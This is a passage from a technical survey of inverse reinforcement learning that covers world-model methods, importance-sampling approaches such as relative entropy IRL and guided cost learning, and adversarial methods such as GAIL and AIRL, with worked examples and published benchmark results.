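However, "the best achievable" means the best with the same world model and the same penalty. In the wall example, the model is exactly right on both roads, so it fully meets the coverage condition, but without a penalty the most likely reward is still −0.39. The guarantee covers how well the learner predicts the expert's choices. The accuracy of the reward also depends on how the model and the penalty treat the actions the expert rejected.

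Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 expert demonstrations and trained the world model on one of three D4RL datasets of varying quality. The ranges below cover the three datasets. ValueDICE, an imitation method that learns a policy without a reward, used only the expert data, as did behavioural cloning.

| Robot | Expert | Zeng and colleagues | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE, as they ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
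| Half-Cheetah | 12,175 | 7,641–11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437–841 |
| Walker2d | 5,384 | 3,989–4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237–959 |
| Hopper | 3,512 | 2,453–3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888–3,350 |

The method outperformed the others on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d with every dataset, and came closest to the expert when the model's training data included expert-level behaviour. On Hopper it never came first, and with the medium-quality data it did worse than plain behavioural cloning.

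The CLARE scores are far below those that Yue and colleagues published. Zeng and colleagues explain that CLARE imitates the whole pool of data when expert samples are a small part of it, which fits the way CLARE redistributes weight. But Yue and colleagues reported 4,978 on Half-Cheetah with ten times as many mediocre pairs as expert ones, so a moderate imbalance can't be the whole explanation. The gap may come from a larger imbalance or from different tuning.

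Zeng and colleagues tested the learned reward by taking the reward learned with the best dataset, using it to label the transitions in another dataset, and training a policy on the labeled transitions. This policy did about as well as one trained by running the full method on the second dataset. The robot and its dynamics were the same in both datasets, so this doesn't test whether the reward still works when the dynamics change.

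### Repairing the model

Both of these 2023 methods leave the model's gaps unfilled and steer the policy away from them. More recent work on world models tries to fill such gaps, although neither of the following studies tested its method on IRL.

Hansen and Wang developed three signals that predict where a model will go wrong. One is how much the prediction varies when the model generates the same step several times from different random noise. They sent agents to collect data where the signals were high. With as few as 50 real trajectories, they could adapt the model to an environment it had never seen. Collecting those trajectories requires further access to the real system, which a learner with only hospital records doesn't have.

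Bhamidipaty and colleagues use human judgement instead of new data. A person picks the more physically realistic of two imagined trajectories, and training raises its probability under the model. The questions focus on places where an ensemble's predictions differ. In a 10 × 10 maze, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. Learning a model from labels alone took about a million of them to match the accuracy from 1,000 recorded transitions, even when a program that knew the true dynamics answered the questions.

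In the wall example, one such comparison could teach the model that cars don't pass through walls, without any change to the reward. The wording of the question matters. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that a person asked which trajectory is better at the task might choose the one that goes through the wall, since it reaches the goal sooner.

### Learning the model on the robot

A learner that can interact with the real system can correct its model as it goes. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold et al., 2026) applied this approach to robot arms, which learned from 10 to 15 demonstrations per task. Each demonstration contained small camera images and the arm's joint readings, but not the actions that produced them. The robot started with untrained networks and no hand-written reward.

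MPAIL2 compresses each observation into 512 numbers and learns to predict how they change after each action. Before moving, the robot samples 512 seven-step plans, scores them with the learned reward and a value function that estimates the reward beyond those steps, and refines the best ones over five rounds. It then executes the first action, stores what happened, and updates all the networks after each episode.

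The reward network learns to score the demonstrated transitions above the robot's own past transitions, all of which really occurred, so imagined visits to impossible states never enter the reward update directly. A faulty prediction can still produce a bad plan, but if the robot tries the plan and fails, the failure becomes training data. This requires that failed attempts not destroy the robot, and Han and colleagues restricted the arm to a safe workspace.

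The table gives success rates in percent, from about 50 trials per task spread over three training runs. Han and colleagues saved copies of the networks during training. The "best" columns use the copy that did best in later tests, and the "final" column uses the last one.

| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, final | World model without the planner, best | Behavioural cloning | Model-free IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
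| Push a block past a line | 100 | 62 | 64 | 94 | 0 |
| Pick up a block and place it | 82 | 68 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55 | 35 | 4 | 34 | 0 |

The pick-and-place result took under 40 minutes, including resets and network updates but not the tests that identified the best copy. Without those tests, a user wouldn't know when to stop training, and by the end the block-pushing success rate had fallen well below that of cloning. Unlike MPAIL2, cloning had the demonstrator's actions.

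The world model also helped the robot learn new tasks. After learning to push a block one way, the robot learned to push it the other way in about 20 minutes, compared with 50 minutes from scratch, and reached a similar best success rate. Copying only the networks that encode observations and predict transitions worked about as well as copying all the networks. This suggests that the benefit came mainly from knowledge of the dynamics, which doesn't depend on the direction of the goal.

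Han and colleagues also measured how the model's error grew as it predicted further ahead. They ran the model on actions the robot had taken and compared the predicted rewards with the rewards for the actual observations. One step ahead, the error was 7 percent of the reward's spread within an episode. At seven steps, the length of a plan, it was 43 percent. The robot took about ten actions a second, so seven steps covered less than a second. These figures come from a single block-pushing run, but they show why the robot replans after every action.

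In the same analysis, replacing the robot's action with another that the planner might have chosen raised the one-step error by only about 9 percent. The model's predictions depended weakly on the action, a mild form of the failure that Hansen and Wang describe.

Another experiment, in simulation, showed that training the encoder on errors in the reward and value predictions can damage the model. When Han and colleagues did this, the encoder's representations of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point in four of five runs. The reward network could then no longer distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and the average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100. MPAIL2 avoids this by training the encoder and the transition model only to predict what happens next.

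### The cost compared with model-free training

The world model reduces the number of real trials needed but requires more computation. Each action takes about 18,000 predicted transitions (512 plans of seven steps, refined five times), while a model-free policy runs its network once. With the same number of trials, the robot learned tasks on which model-free IRL never succeeded. RLPD, a model-free reinforcement learning method, also never succeeded, although it was given rewards and the demonstrator's actions.

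Han and colleagues caution that these zeros come from limited training and don't show what the methods could eventually achieve. RLPD usually starts with a pre-trained vision network, which they withheld from every method for a fair comparison. In simulation, model-free IRL did learn to push a block from images. After 500 rounds of training, it succeeded on 59 percent of trials, compared with 73 percent for MPAIL2 and 35 percent for the world model without the planner, though the results varied widely between runs.

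## Can samples from the real system replace the model?

A learner with access to the real system could measure its current policy's feature counts by running the policy. But the reward changes many times during training, and each change would require a new policy and new trials. Importance sampling avoids most of these trials by reweighting trajectories collected under one policy to stand for trajectories from another distribution.

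### Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy U, such as one that picks every action with equal probability. On the real system this policy produces trajectories with some distribution Q(τ). The learner looks for the distribution P that stays closest to Q while roughly matching the demonstrator's feature counts f̂:

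minimise Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/Q(τ)) subject to |Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i.

The tolerance εᵢ allows for noise in counts that come from only a few demonstrations. Giving each feature a multiplier θᵢ and setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero makes log(P(τ)/Q(τ)) equal to θ·f(τ) plus a constant, so

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ).

The multipliers again act as reward weights. The learner adjusts them until P's feature counts match the demonstrator's, but it can't compute P's counts directly because Q contains the unknown transition model T.

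Suppose it has trajectories from a sampling policy π, which may differ from U. Each trajectory's importance weight is its unnormalised probability under P divided by its probability under π. With d(s₀) for the probability of the starting state, and products over the steps of the trajectory, this is

w(τ) = [d(s₀) Π T(s'|s,a) U(a|s) × exp(θ·f(τ))] / [d(s₀) Π T(s'|s,a) π(a|s)].

The same dynamics produced both distributions, so **every factor of T appears above and below the line and cancels**:

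w(τ) = Π [U(a|s)/π(a|s)] × exp(θ·f(τ)).

The learner knows everything that is left. Dividing by the sum of the weights takes care of Z as well, and the gradient for each feature becomes

f̂ᵢ − Σ w(τ) fᵢ(τ) / Σ w(τ) − εᵢ × (the sign of θᵢ),

where the last term pulls each reward weight towards zero.

In the shortcut example, suppose the learner makes 200 trips and picks its road by tossing a coin. About 100 trips take the long road, 50 take the shortcut successfully and 50 end in the ditch. If U is also a coin toss, each of the 150 successful trips has weight exp(1) and each ditch trip has weight exp(r). Ditch trips make up a tenth of the total weight, as they do in the demonstrations, when r = −0.10. A learner that took the shortcut on only 20 of its 200 trips would weight those trips by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the others by 0.5/0.9, and would get the same answer. The learner never estimates the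 chance of landing in the ditch, because the samples already contain ditch trips in the right proportion.

The 2008 formula gave this same answer with the correct odds, whereas the causal method infers −1.77, which is far from it. The first two agree because, as Snoswell and colleagues explain, MaxEnt IRL is relative entropy IRL with a uniform baseline policy when all trajectories have equal length.

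The choice of baseline changes the inferred reward. If U takes the shortcut on 20 percent of trips, as the driver does, then Q matches the driver's ditch visits without reweighting, and the learner infers r = 1, the same as the goal. The inferred reward describes only how the demonstrator differs from the baseline, so the learner can infer nothing when the baseline is copied from the demonstrator.

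### Racing, gridworld and ball-in-a-cup

Boularias and colleagues tested the method with ten demonstrations per task. In the first two tasks, they scored each inferred reward by planning with the true dynamics, so planning errors did not affect the comparison.

The first task was a racetrack with 5,100 states, where steering commands worked 90 percent of the time at low speed and 20 percent at high speed. Relative entropy IRL and MaxEnt IRL with an estimated transition model both found rewards that led to nearly optimal driving. MaxEnt IRL was given the states that could follow each action, so it had to estimate only the chance of success. A classifier that copied the action from the nearest demonstrated state needed about 100 demonstrations to do as well.

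The second task was a 50 × 50 gridworld in which moves succeeded 70 percent of the time. Relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the true one from ten randomly generated trajectories of 100 steps. MaxEnt IRL with an estimated model failed to learn that the goal was valuable, and its policies earned an average reward of zero. Boularias and colleagues attribute this failure to the estimated model, because the trajectories started anywhere on the grid and the data were therefore sparse. Even a thousand such trajectories would provide about ten transitions for each combination of cell and direction.

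Ten trajectories are enough in a grid of 2,500 cells probably because this task requires little precision, which so few samples seem unable to provide. Random walks rarely reach the goal, so their count of goal visits is close to zero, while the demonstrator's is not. The learner therefore raises the goal's reward, which can be the right direction even if the size of the change is wrong.

The third task was ball-in-a-cup, in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. From ten recorded human movements, the method learned a reward with 290 features. In results averaged over three runs, policies trained on that reward caught the ball every time once the learner had 1,000 sampled trajectories. However, one of the features was whether the ball was in the cup, which was also the test of success. The policy search also started from human movements that Boularias and colleagues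 had altered just enough to miss.

### What the weights cost

The learner can collect its trajectories once and reuse them for every new reward. It can also use logged data if it knows, or can estimate, the probabilities with which the logged actions were chosen. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the importance-sampling estimate of Z is unbiased as long as every trajectory has some chance of being sampled. However, this condition doesn't determine how many samples are needed for a usable estimate.

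When the dynamics are deterministic, the target distribution P also comes from a policy, and the weight, scaled to average 1, is a product of one ratio per step. Suppose the learner samples one of two actions by coin toss, while the target policy picks one of them 66 percent of the time. The ratio is then 1.32 for that action and 0.68 for the other. Its average is 1, and its second moment, the average of its square, is 1.1.

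The second moments of the weights multiply over independent steps, so a second moment of 1.1 per step grows to about 13,800 over 100 steps. The effective sample size is roughly the number of trajectories divided by this figure, so a million trajectories are about as informative as 70 drawn from the target. A typical trajectory has a weight of 0.005, and a few rare ones account for nearly all of the total weight. Over 20 steps the second moment is only 6.7, so the method suits short tasks or a sampling policy that is already close to the target.

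Small samples also introduce a bias. The likelihood contains log Z, and the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average, so the learner tends to overestimate how well its reward explains the demonstrations.

### Guided cost learning

A fixed sampling policy can't stay close to a target that moves as the reward changes. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore improve the sampling policy along with the reward, which they represent with a neural network. With rewards in place of their costs, the learner minimises

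loss = −(average R(τ) over demonstrations) + log(average of exp(R(τ))/q(τ) over samples),

where q(τ) is the probability of drawing the sample. The second term estimates log Z. Its variance would be lowest if q were proportional to exp(R(τ)), since all the weights would then be equal. The sampling policy starts as a random controller or as a rough fit to the demonstrations, and the learner repeats three steps:

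1. It runs the current policy a few times on the real system and adds the trajectories to a pool of all earlier samples.
2. It updates the reward network by gradient steps, each using a random batch of demonstrations and a random batch from the pool.
3. It improves the policy under the new reward plus an entropy bonus, without letting it move far from the previous policy.

A partial improvement in step 3 is enough, because the weights correct for the remaining difference between the samples and the target.

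This step does use a model. The learner fits a linear approximation of the dynamics at each time step to the latest samples, then uses it to compute a better controller. The limit on how far the policy can move keeps the robot where the approximation is reasonable. An error in this local model gives a worse sampling policy and noisier weights, but the trajectories in the reward update still come from the real system, unlike rollouts in a world model.

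### Keeping the reward under control

Finn and colleagues found that the loss often fell without limit in small batches. A flexible network can keep raising the reward of the demonstrations if no sample lies near them, because the increase doesn't affect the estimate of Z. They fixed this by adding the demonstrations to the samples. Calculating the weights then requires the probability of each trajectory under the whole mixture. The learner averages the densities of all the policies it has used for the robot's own samples, and fits a bell curve to the recorded trajectories for the demonstrations.

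*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes the mixture as half demonstrations and half policy samples. If the density estimate is accurate and the learned reward reproduces the demonstrator, no weight can exceed 2, however long the trajectory. But a few dozen demonstrations may account for most of the total weight. If the robot's own samples are all poor, the two averages in the gradient come from nearly the same trajectories and cancel, so the reward barely changes.

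Some earlier papers had suggested dropping the importance weights. In a check on a simulated point mass, this gave about the right average motion but too much variation around it. In MaxEnt IRL, more variation implies a weaker preference, so the inferred reward would understate how strong the demonstrator's preferences are. Leaving out the entropy bonus removed the variation altogether.

A neural network can also fit the demonstrations with many different rewards, so the method adds two penalties:

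- The first sums [(c(t+1) − c(t)) − (c(t) − c(t−1))]² over each trajectory, where c(t) is the cost of the state at time t. This favours costs that change at a steady rate.
- The second sums max(0, c(t) − c(t−1) − 1)² over each demonstration. Its purpose is to make the cost fall steadily as the demonstrator approaches the goal, although as published it penalises only increases of more than 1 per step.

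Without the first penalty, the simulated robot failed to insert a peg into a hole. The second penalty helped in three of four settings. Both suit tasks that consist of reaching a target. A demonstrator who has to back away from a target before approaching it again would violate the assumption behind the second penalty. Part of what the learner infers comes from the penalties rather than from the demonstrations.

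### Simulated and real robots

The simulated tasks were steering around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm. The reward networks had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. Guided cost learning generally came closer to the target than relative entropy IRL and a second sampling method, both of which used a fixed set of samples. Giving those two methods more samples mostly didn't help, because the extra trajectories came from the same unsuitable distribution. The comparison somewhat favours guided cost learning, because the simulated demonstrator had learned its behaviour with the same policy-improvement algorithm as the learner.

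Finn and colleagues then taught a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm. The researchers' hand-written cost function for the dish task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

The table gives success rates, with the number of sampled trajectories in brackets. For pouring, success is the share of almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions. The last column is for a new policy that the robot learned from the finished reward.

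| Task and type of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, its own policy | Guided cost learning, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% (100) | 100% (90) | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% (150 per position) | 84.7% (75 and 130) | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler quadratic form | 0% (150) | 0% (120) | not reported |

Each trajectory lasted five seconds, so the 90 samples for the dish took under eight minutes of robot motion. The counts exclude the trials needed to train a new policy on the finished reward.

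The drop from 84.7 to 34 percent matters most for anyone who wants the reward itself. The samples followed the policy, so the reward was accurate only near the trajectories the policy produced. A robot that started learning afresh could reach regions where nothing had constrained the reward. Finn and colleagues suggest that on such tasks one can keep the policy and discard the reward. That is reasonable if the only goal is to get almonds into a cup, but it gives up the advantage IRL was supposed to have over copying behaviour.

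### Random outcomes

Both methods give a trajectory a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), with or without factors of T in front. Gleave and Toyer consider this form well founded only for deterministic dynamics. When outcomes are random, both methods therefore have the same optimistic bias as the 2008 formula. In the shortcut example, the estimate approaches −0.10 rather than −1.77 as the number of samples grows.

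Finn, Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that their analysis largely carries over to random dynamics, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the reward and so drop out of the ratios. This is correct, but it doesn't remove the need to know the dynamics. In the causal version, the weight (with γ = 1) is

w(τ) = Π exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) / π(a|s).

Q(s,a) still depends on the transition model. The simpler weight exp(R(τ)) avoids planning only because these values cancel along the trajectory when the dynamics are deterministic.

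Random outcomes also limit how much a better sampling policy can help. At r = −0.10, the formula assigns 60 percent of trips to the long road, 30 percent to successful shortcuts and 10 percent to the ditch. A policy that takes the shortcut 40 percent of the time produces these outcomes on 60, 20 and 20 percent of trips, so the weights are 1, 1.5 and 0.5 and their second moment is 1.1. No other policy gives a noticeably lower second moment. On a journey with 100 such forks, the second moment would be in the thousands even under the best sampling policy.

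The trajectory form is still widely used. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the exponentiated reward by the transition probabilities, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also includes the dynamics in this form for random environments. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and still estimates Z by importance sampling. Choosing the samples also remains a research problem. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) proposes a way to weight each observed trajectory's contribution to Z.

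### What exact computation adds

When a sampled method infers a bad reward, the cause may be noise in the weights or the formula itself. The exact recursions of Snoswell and colleagues can distinguish these causes on small problems, because they compute Z and the feature counts without sampling. They need the full transition model, so they can be used to check model-free methods but not to replace them.

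Their test on FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with holes, shows how much inexact feature counts can matter. They measured the value an agent loses, summed over all states, when it plans with the inferred reward instead of the true one. With 50 demonstrations, the loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the procedure published in 2008, and 597 for a revised version from 2010. All three use the same formula for the probability of a trajectory.

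The remaining loss of 55 came from failed demonstrations, not from approximate counts. Even an optimal agent reaches the goal in only about 82 percent of attempts on FrozenLake, so some demonstrations failed. When Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful attempts, the loss fell to zero. This fits a formula that treats outcomes as choices, which would count an accidental fall as evidence about what the demonstrator wanted. The researchers could remove the failures because they knew what counts as success on FrozenLake, but that information isn't available to a learner that is still inferring the reward.

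Snoswell and colleagues also propose a model-free version of MaxEnt IRL that uses the estimator of Boularias and colleagues with U set to 1. They warn that it may be biased when trajectories differ in length.

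## Does adversarial training remove the need for a model?

Importance weights for whole trajectories become unreliable as the trajectories get longer. Adversarial training avoids these weights by comparing single state–action pairs. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrator's pairs from the learner's. The learner turns the discriminator's output into a reward and changes its policy until the two kinds of pair are hard to tell apart.

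Adversarial training avoids both passes of MaxEnt IRL but needs many trials. The dynamics determine whether it also produces a reward that can be used elsewhere.

### A classifier instead of a forward pass

The forward pass computes the occupancy measure ρ(s,a), which is how often a policy is expected to take action a in state s. Suppose the discriminator receives equal numbers of pairs from both sides and outputs D(s,a), the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training leads to

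D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)),

where ρ_E belongs to the demonstrator and ρ_π to the learner. Therefore D/(1 − D) equals ρ_E/ρ_π. The classifier estimates the ratio of the two occupancy measures, and nobody has to calculate either of them.

In the shortcut example, suppose the learner picks its road by tossing a coin. In 100 trips each, the driver takes the shortcut 20 times and the learner 50 times. A shortcut trip therefore has a 20/70 chance of being the driver's and a 50/70 chance of being the learner's, a ratio of 0.4. For the long road the ratio is 80/50, or 1.6. If the learner uses the logarithm of the ratio as its reward, it earns −0.92 for the shortcut and +0.47 for the long road, so it shifts towards the long road. The calculation doesn't use the chance of ending up in the ditch.

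Ordinary reinforcement learning replaces soft value iteration. The learner has a reward for every state-action pair, so it can try actions on the real system and see what they lead to.

Adversarial training replaces the third use of the transition model with the assumption that the demonstrator and the learner act under the same dynamics. This assumption is needed because the discriminator treats any difference in visits as a difference in behaviour.

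### Generative adversarial imitation learning

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) showed that running maximum causal entropy IRL and then reinforcement learning on the inferred reward produces a policy that balances its entropy against the distance between its occupancy measure and the demonstrator's. They allowed the reward to be any function of state and action, with a penalty to prevent overfitting, and this penalty determines how to measure the distance. For example, a penalty that restricts the reward to a bounded weighted sum of features gives the distance between feature counts that Abbeel and Ng used. With no penalty, the two occupancy measures must match exactly.

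An exact match is no use with a finite dataset, because the policy would have to avoid every pair that the demonstrations happen to leave out. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well an ideal classifier could separate two distributions. Their method, GAIL, solves

min over π, max over D: E_E[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

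where E_E and E_π average over the demonstrator's and the learner's pairs, H is causal entropy and λ sets its weight. (They label the two classes the other way round.) Generative adversarial networks use the same contest to produce images, with one network making pictures and another trying to tell them from photographs.

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It runs the current policy on the system and records the state–action pairs.
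2. It adjusts the discriminator to separate these pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. It improves the policy with −log(1 − D) as the reward. For this it uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move in one step.

The formulation is still in use. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several agents, presents GAIL as the same occupancy-matching problem.

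The table gives Ho and Ermon's average scores on four simulated robots, each with the smallest set of demonstrations they tried.

| Task | Demonstrated pairs (approx.) | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert | Pairs collected during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 200 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 | 25 million |
| Ant | 200 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 4,000 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 | 75 million |
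| Reacher | 200 | −11 | −67 | −4 | 10 million |

GAIL needs very few demonstrations on the first three tasks. The comparison with behavioral cloning is somewhat biased in GAIL's favor, because each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the trajectories are subsampled to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories.

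On Reacher, a task in which an arm moves its tip to a target, GAIL trained on four demonstrations scored worse than a random policy, which averages −43. With 11 demonstrations, it scored −6, about the same as behavioral cloning.

### Why GAIL leaves no reward behind

The discriminator's output measures how the demonstrator differs from the learner's current policy, so it changes as the learner does, even when the demonstrator's preferences stay the same. Suppose the driver takes the shortcut on 20 percent of trips. When the learner takes it on half of its trips, the log ratio for the shortcut is log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. If the learner overshoots and takes it on only 10 percent, the log ratio becomes log(0.2/0.1), or +0.69.

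Once the learner's policy matches the driver's, the discriminator's output D is ½ for every state-action pair, so every action earns the same reward. A new learner could not learn the driver's behavior from this reward. A discriminator saved from earlier in training would only help correct the policy the original learner had at that point. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as IRL.

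### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a reward by writing the learner's policy into the discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

The learner knows π, so the network only has to learn f. Finn, Christiano and colleagues proposed the same form for whole trajectories, as a version of guided cost learning. Fu and colleagues implemented that proposal and found that it failed on three of four benchmark tasks, because a discriminator over trajectories overfits easily. Their method, AIRL, works on single state-action pairs.

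Setting this expression equal to the ideal classifier's output gives

exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s) × (demonstrator's visits to s) / (learner's visits to s).

The learner's action probabilities cancel, so f at the fork doesn't depend on which road the learner currently prefers. Every trip starts there, so the ratio of visits is 1, and f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for the long road and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the shortcut. In longer tasks, the ratio of visits distorts f until the learner visits each place as often as the demonstrator does.

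The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The expected sum of this reward over a trajectory is the expected total of f plus the policy's entropy. The learner therefore solves the same problem as soft value iteration with f as the reward.

At the optimum the learner's policy equals the demonstrator's and D is ½ everywhere, so exp f = π_E. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator acts with probability exp(Q − V), so

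f(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

This quantity is the soft advantage, the value of an action relative to the soft value of the state.

Gleave and Toyer also show that if f is a soft advantage and π is the corresponding policy, the discriminator's gradient is half the usual MaxEnt IRL difference between demonstrations and policy samples. The result holds for deterministic dynamics without discounting, although people routinely use AIRL with discounting. They add that nothing guarantees that f is a soft advantage before the optimum, or that training reaches the optimum.

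The advantage works as a reward on the roads where the learner inferred it, but it depends on the transition probabilities of those roads. Suppose repairs reduce the chance of ending in the ditch on the shortcut from 50 to 10 percent. A driver with a ditch reward of −1.77 would now take the shortcut on 43 percent of trips, but a navigation system that uses f would still predict 20 percent.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

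To get a reward that survives such a change, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which has the same form as the full expression. Fu and colleagues prove that at the optimum g equals the true reward and h equals the soft value function, each up to a constant. A user can then discard h and plan with g under new dynamics.

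The proof also requires the dynamics to be decomposable, meaning that every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

Gleave and Toyer point out that an ordinary grid can fail this test. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard and every move goes up, down, left or right, the agent always moves to a cell of the opposite colour, so no cell can lead to both colours. The reward is then ambiguous even if it depends only on the state. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 10 from every white cell and adding 9 to every black cell leaves behaviour unchanged, because the agent has to alternate between them. But if a later version of the task lets the agent stand still, the altered reward will favour staying on a black cell. Including a "stay" action from the start links all the cells and removes the ambiguity.

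It is unclear how often the condition holds. Fu and colleagues say the environments in their experiments satisfy it, but Gleave and Toyer write that they could not determine whether standard robot simulations and Atari games do.

### When outcomes are random

If an action can have several outcomes, there may be no function of s and s' that equals the advantage. As Gleave and Toyer explain, two actions can lead to the same next state and still have different advantages. In the shortcut example, both roads can lead from the fork to the goal. The long road's advantage is −0.22 and the shortcut's is −1.61, but f assigns only one value to the move from fork to goal.

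Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. With the correct reward, f would be −0.22 for reaching the goal and −3.00 for the ditch, which average to −1.61 for the shortcut. But the discriminator classifies each transition separately, without first averaging over outcomes. Only the shortcut leads to the ditch, so the ideal discriminator sets f for that transition to log 0.2, or −1.61. Both roads lead to the goal, so f for that transition falls between the values for the two roads.

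Solving for the point where neither the discriminator nor the policy can improve gives an f of −0.44 for the goal and a policy that takes the shortcut on 36 percent of trips instead of 20. Each trip ends at the goal or in the ditch, so the difference in h between them serves as the difference in reward. This gives the ditch a reward of −0.17, but the correct value is −1.77. The error is nearly the same with the 2008 formula, which gives a ditch reward of −0.10 and a policy that takes the shortcut on 40 percent of trips.

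Making f a function of state and action, without the split, restores the correct 20 percent. But this f is the advantage again, and recovering the ditch's reward from it requires the transition probabilities.

One experiment by Fu and colleagues seems to be evidence against this. They generated small problems with 16 states, four actions and random transition matrices. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and planning with it under a new transition matrix gave optimal behaviour. A state–action reward did only slightly better than random choice under the new matrix. But only one of the 16 states gave any reward, so the possible next states probably differed little in value, whereas the outcomes in the shortcut example differ by 2.77. The bias should be small when the next states differ little in value.

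### How well the rewards transferred

Fu and colleagues also tested transfer on two larger tasks. In a maze, the agent had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. In the second task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled for the test, so it had to turn round and crawl with its hind legs. A new policy trained on the inferred reward scored 130.3, while the policy GAIL had learned before the change scored −58.8 and failed to move forward. The inferred reward was therefore useful, but training on the true reward scored much higher, at 315.5.

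Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tests and added their own method, EAIRL, whose reward depends on state and action. EAIRL ties the shaping term to empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. The table gives their average scores over five runs. "Expert" means a policy trained on the true reward.

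| Task | Expert | AIRL, state-only reward | AIRL, state–action reward | EAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, wall moved | −5.0 | −8.1 | −19.3 | −7.0 |
| Ant, two legs disabled | 433 | 176 | 46 | 348 |
| Ant, unchanged | 935 | 271 | 646 | 641 |
| Half-Cheetah, unchanged | 2,140 | 121 | 1,826 | 1,870 |

Qureshi and colleagues had an interest in AIRL doing badly, but the score they report for it on the disabled ant, 41 percent of the expert's, matches the one in the other paper. They attribute the shortfall to the true reward, which penalises large forces in the joints. A reward that depends only on the state can't include this penalty, so the ant moves violently and sometimes flips over.

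Restricting the reward to states improves transfer, but the bottom two rows show that it makes imitation much worse when nothing has changed. Fu and colleagues found a smaller drop on Half-Cheetah, with a score of 892 for the state-only reward and 1,840 for the state–action one. EAIRL did well on all four tasks, although no theorem guarantees that its reward will still work when the dynamics change. The robots' simulated physics is deterministic, so none of these results tests the problem with random outcomes.

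### Millions of trials

GAIL collected 25 million state-action pairs to learn from about 200 demonstrated pairs. A robot that takes ten actions a second would have to run for a month without stopping to collect that many. Ho and Ermon report that TRPO needed a comparable number of samples to train the experts from the true reward. Most of the samples are therefore needed to learn by trial and error without a model, and inferring the reward adds few.

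GAIL discards its data after each policy update. Kostrikov and colleagues keep every transition in a buffer and train both the discriminator and the policy on it. This cut the number of trials by a factor of ten on average, which still means about three days for the robot. In principle, the old transitions need importance weights because they came from earlier policies, but Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because they are hard to estimate and can make the updates noisy. Their discriminator therefore compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all the learner's past policies. They report that this works well in practice, with a penalty that keeps the discriminator from overfitting.

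A buffer reduces the number of new trials needed but doesn't eliminate them, so a learner with only logged data can't use the method.

Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL, being model-free, will generally need more interaction with the environment than model-based methods. They expect the most sample-efficient approach to combine a well-chosen model of the environment with the ability to ask the demonstrator what to do, which GAIL lacks.

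### Rewards for staying alive

Many simulated tasks end early when the agent reaches its goal or falls over. Implementations usually give zero reward after that, so the sign of the earlier rewards matters. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so an agent can collect more of it by prolonging the episode, whatever the discriminator has learned.

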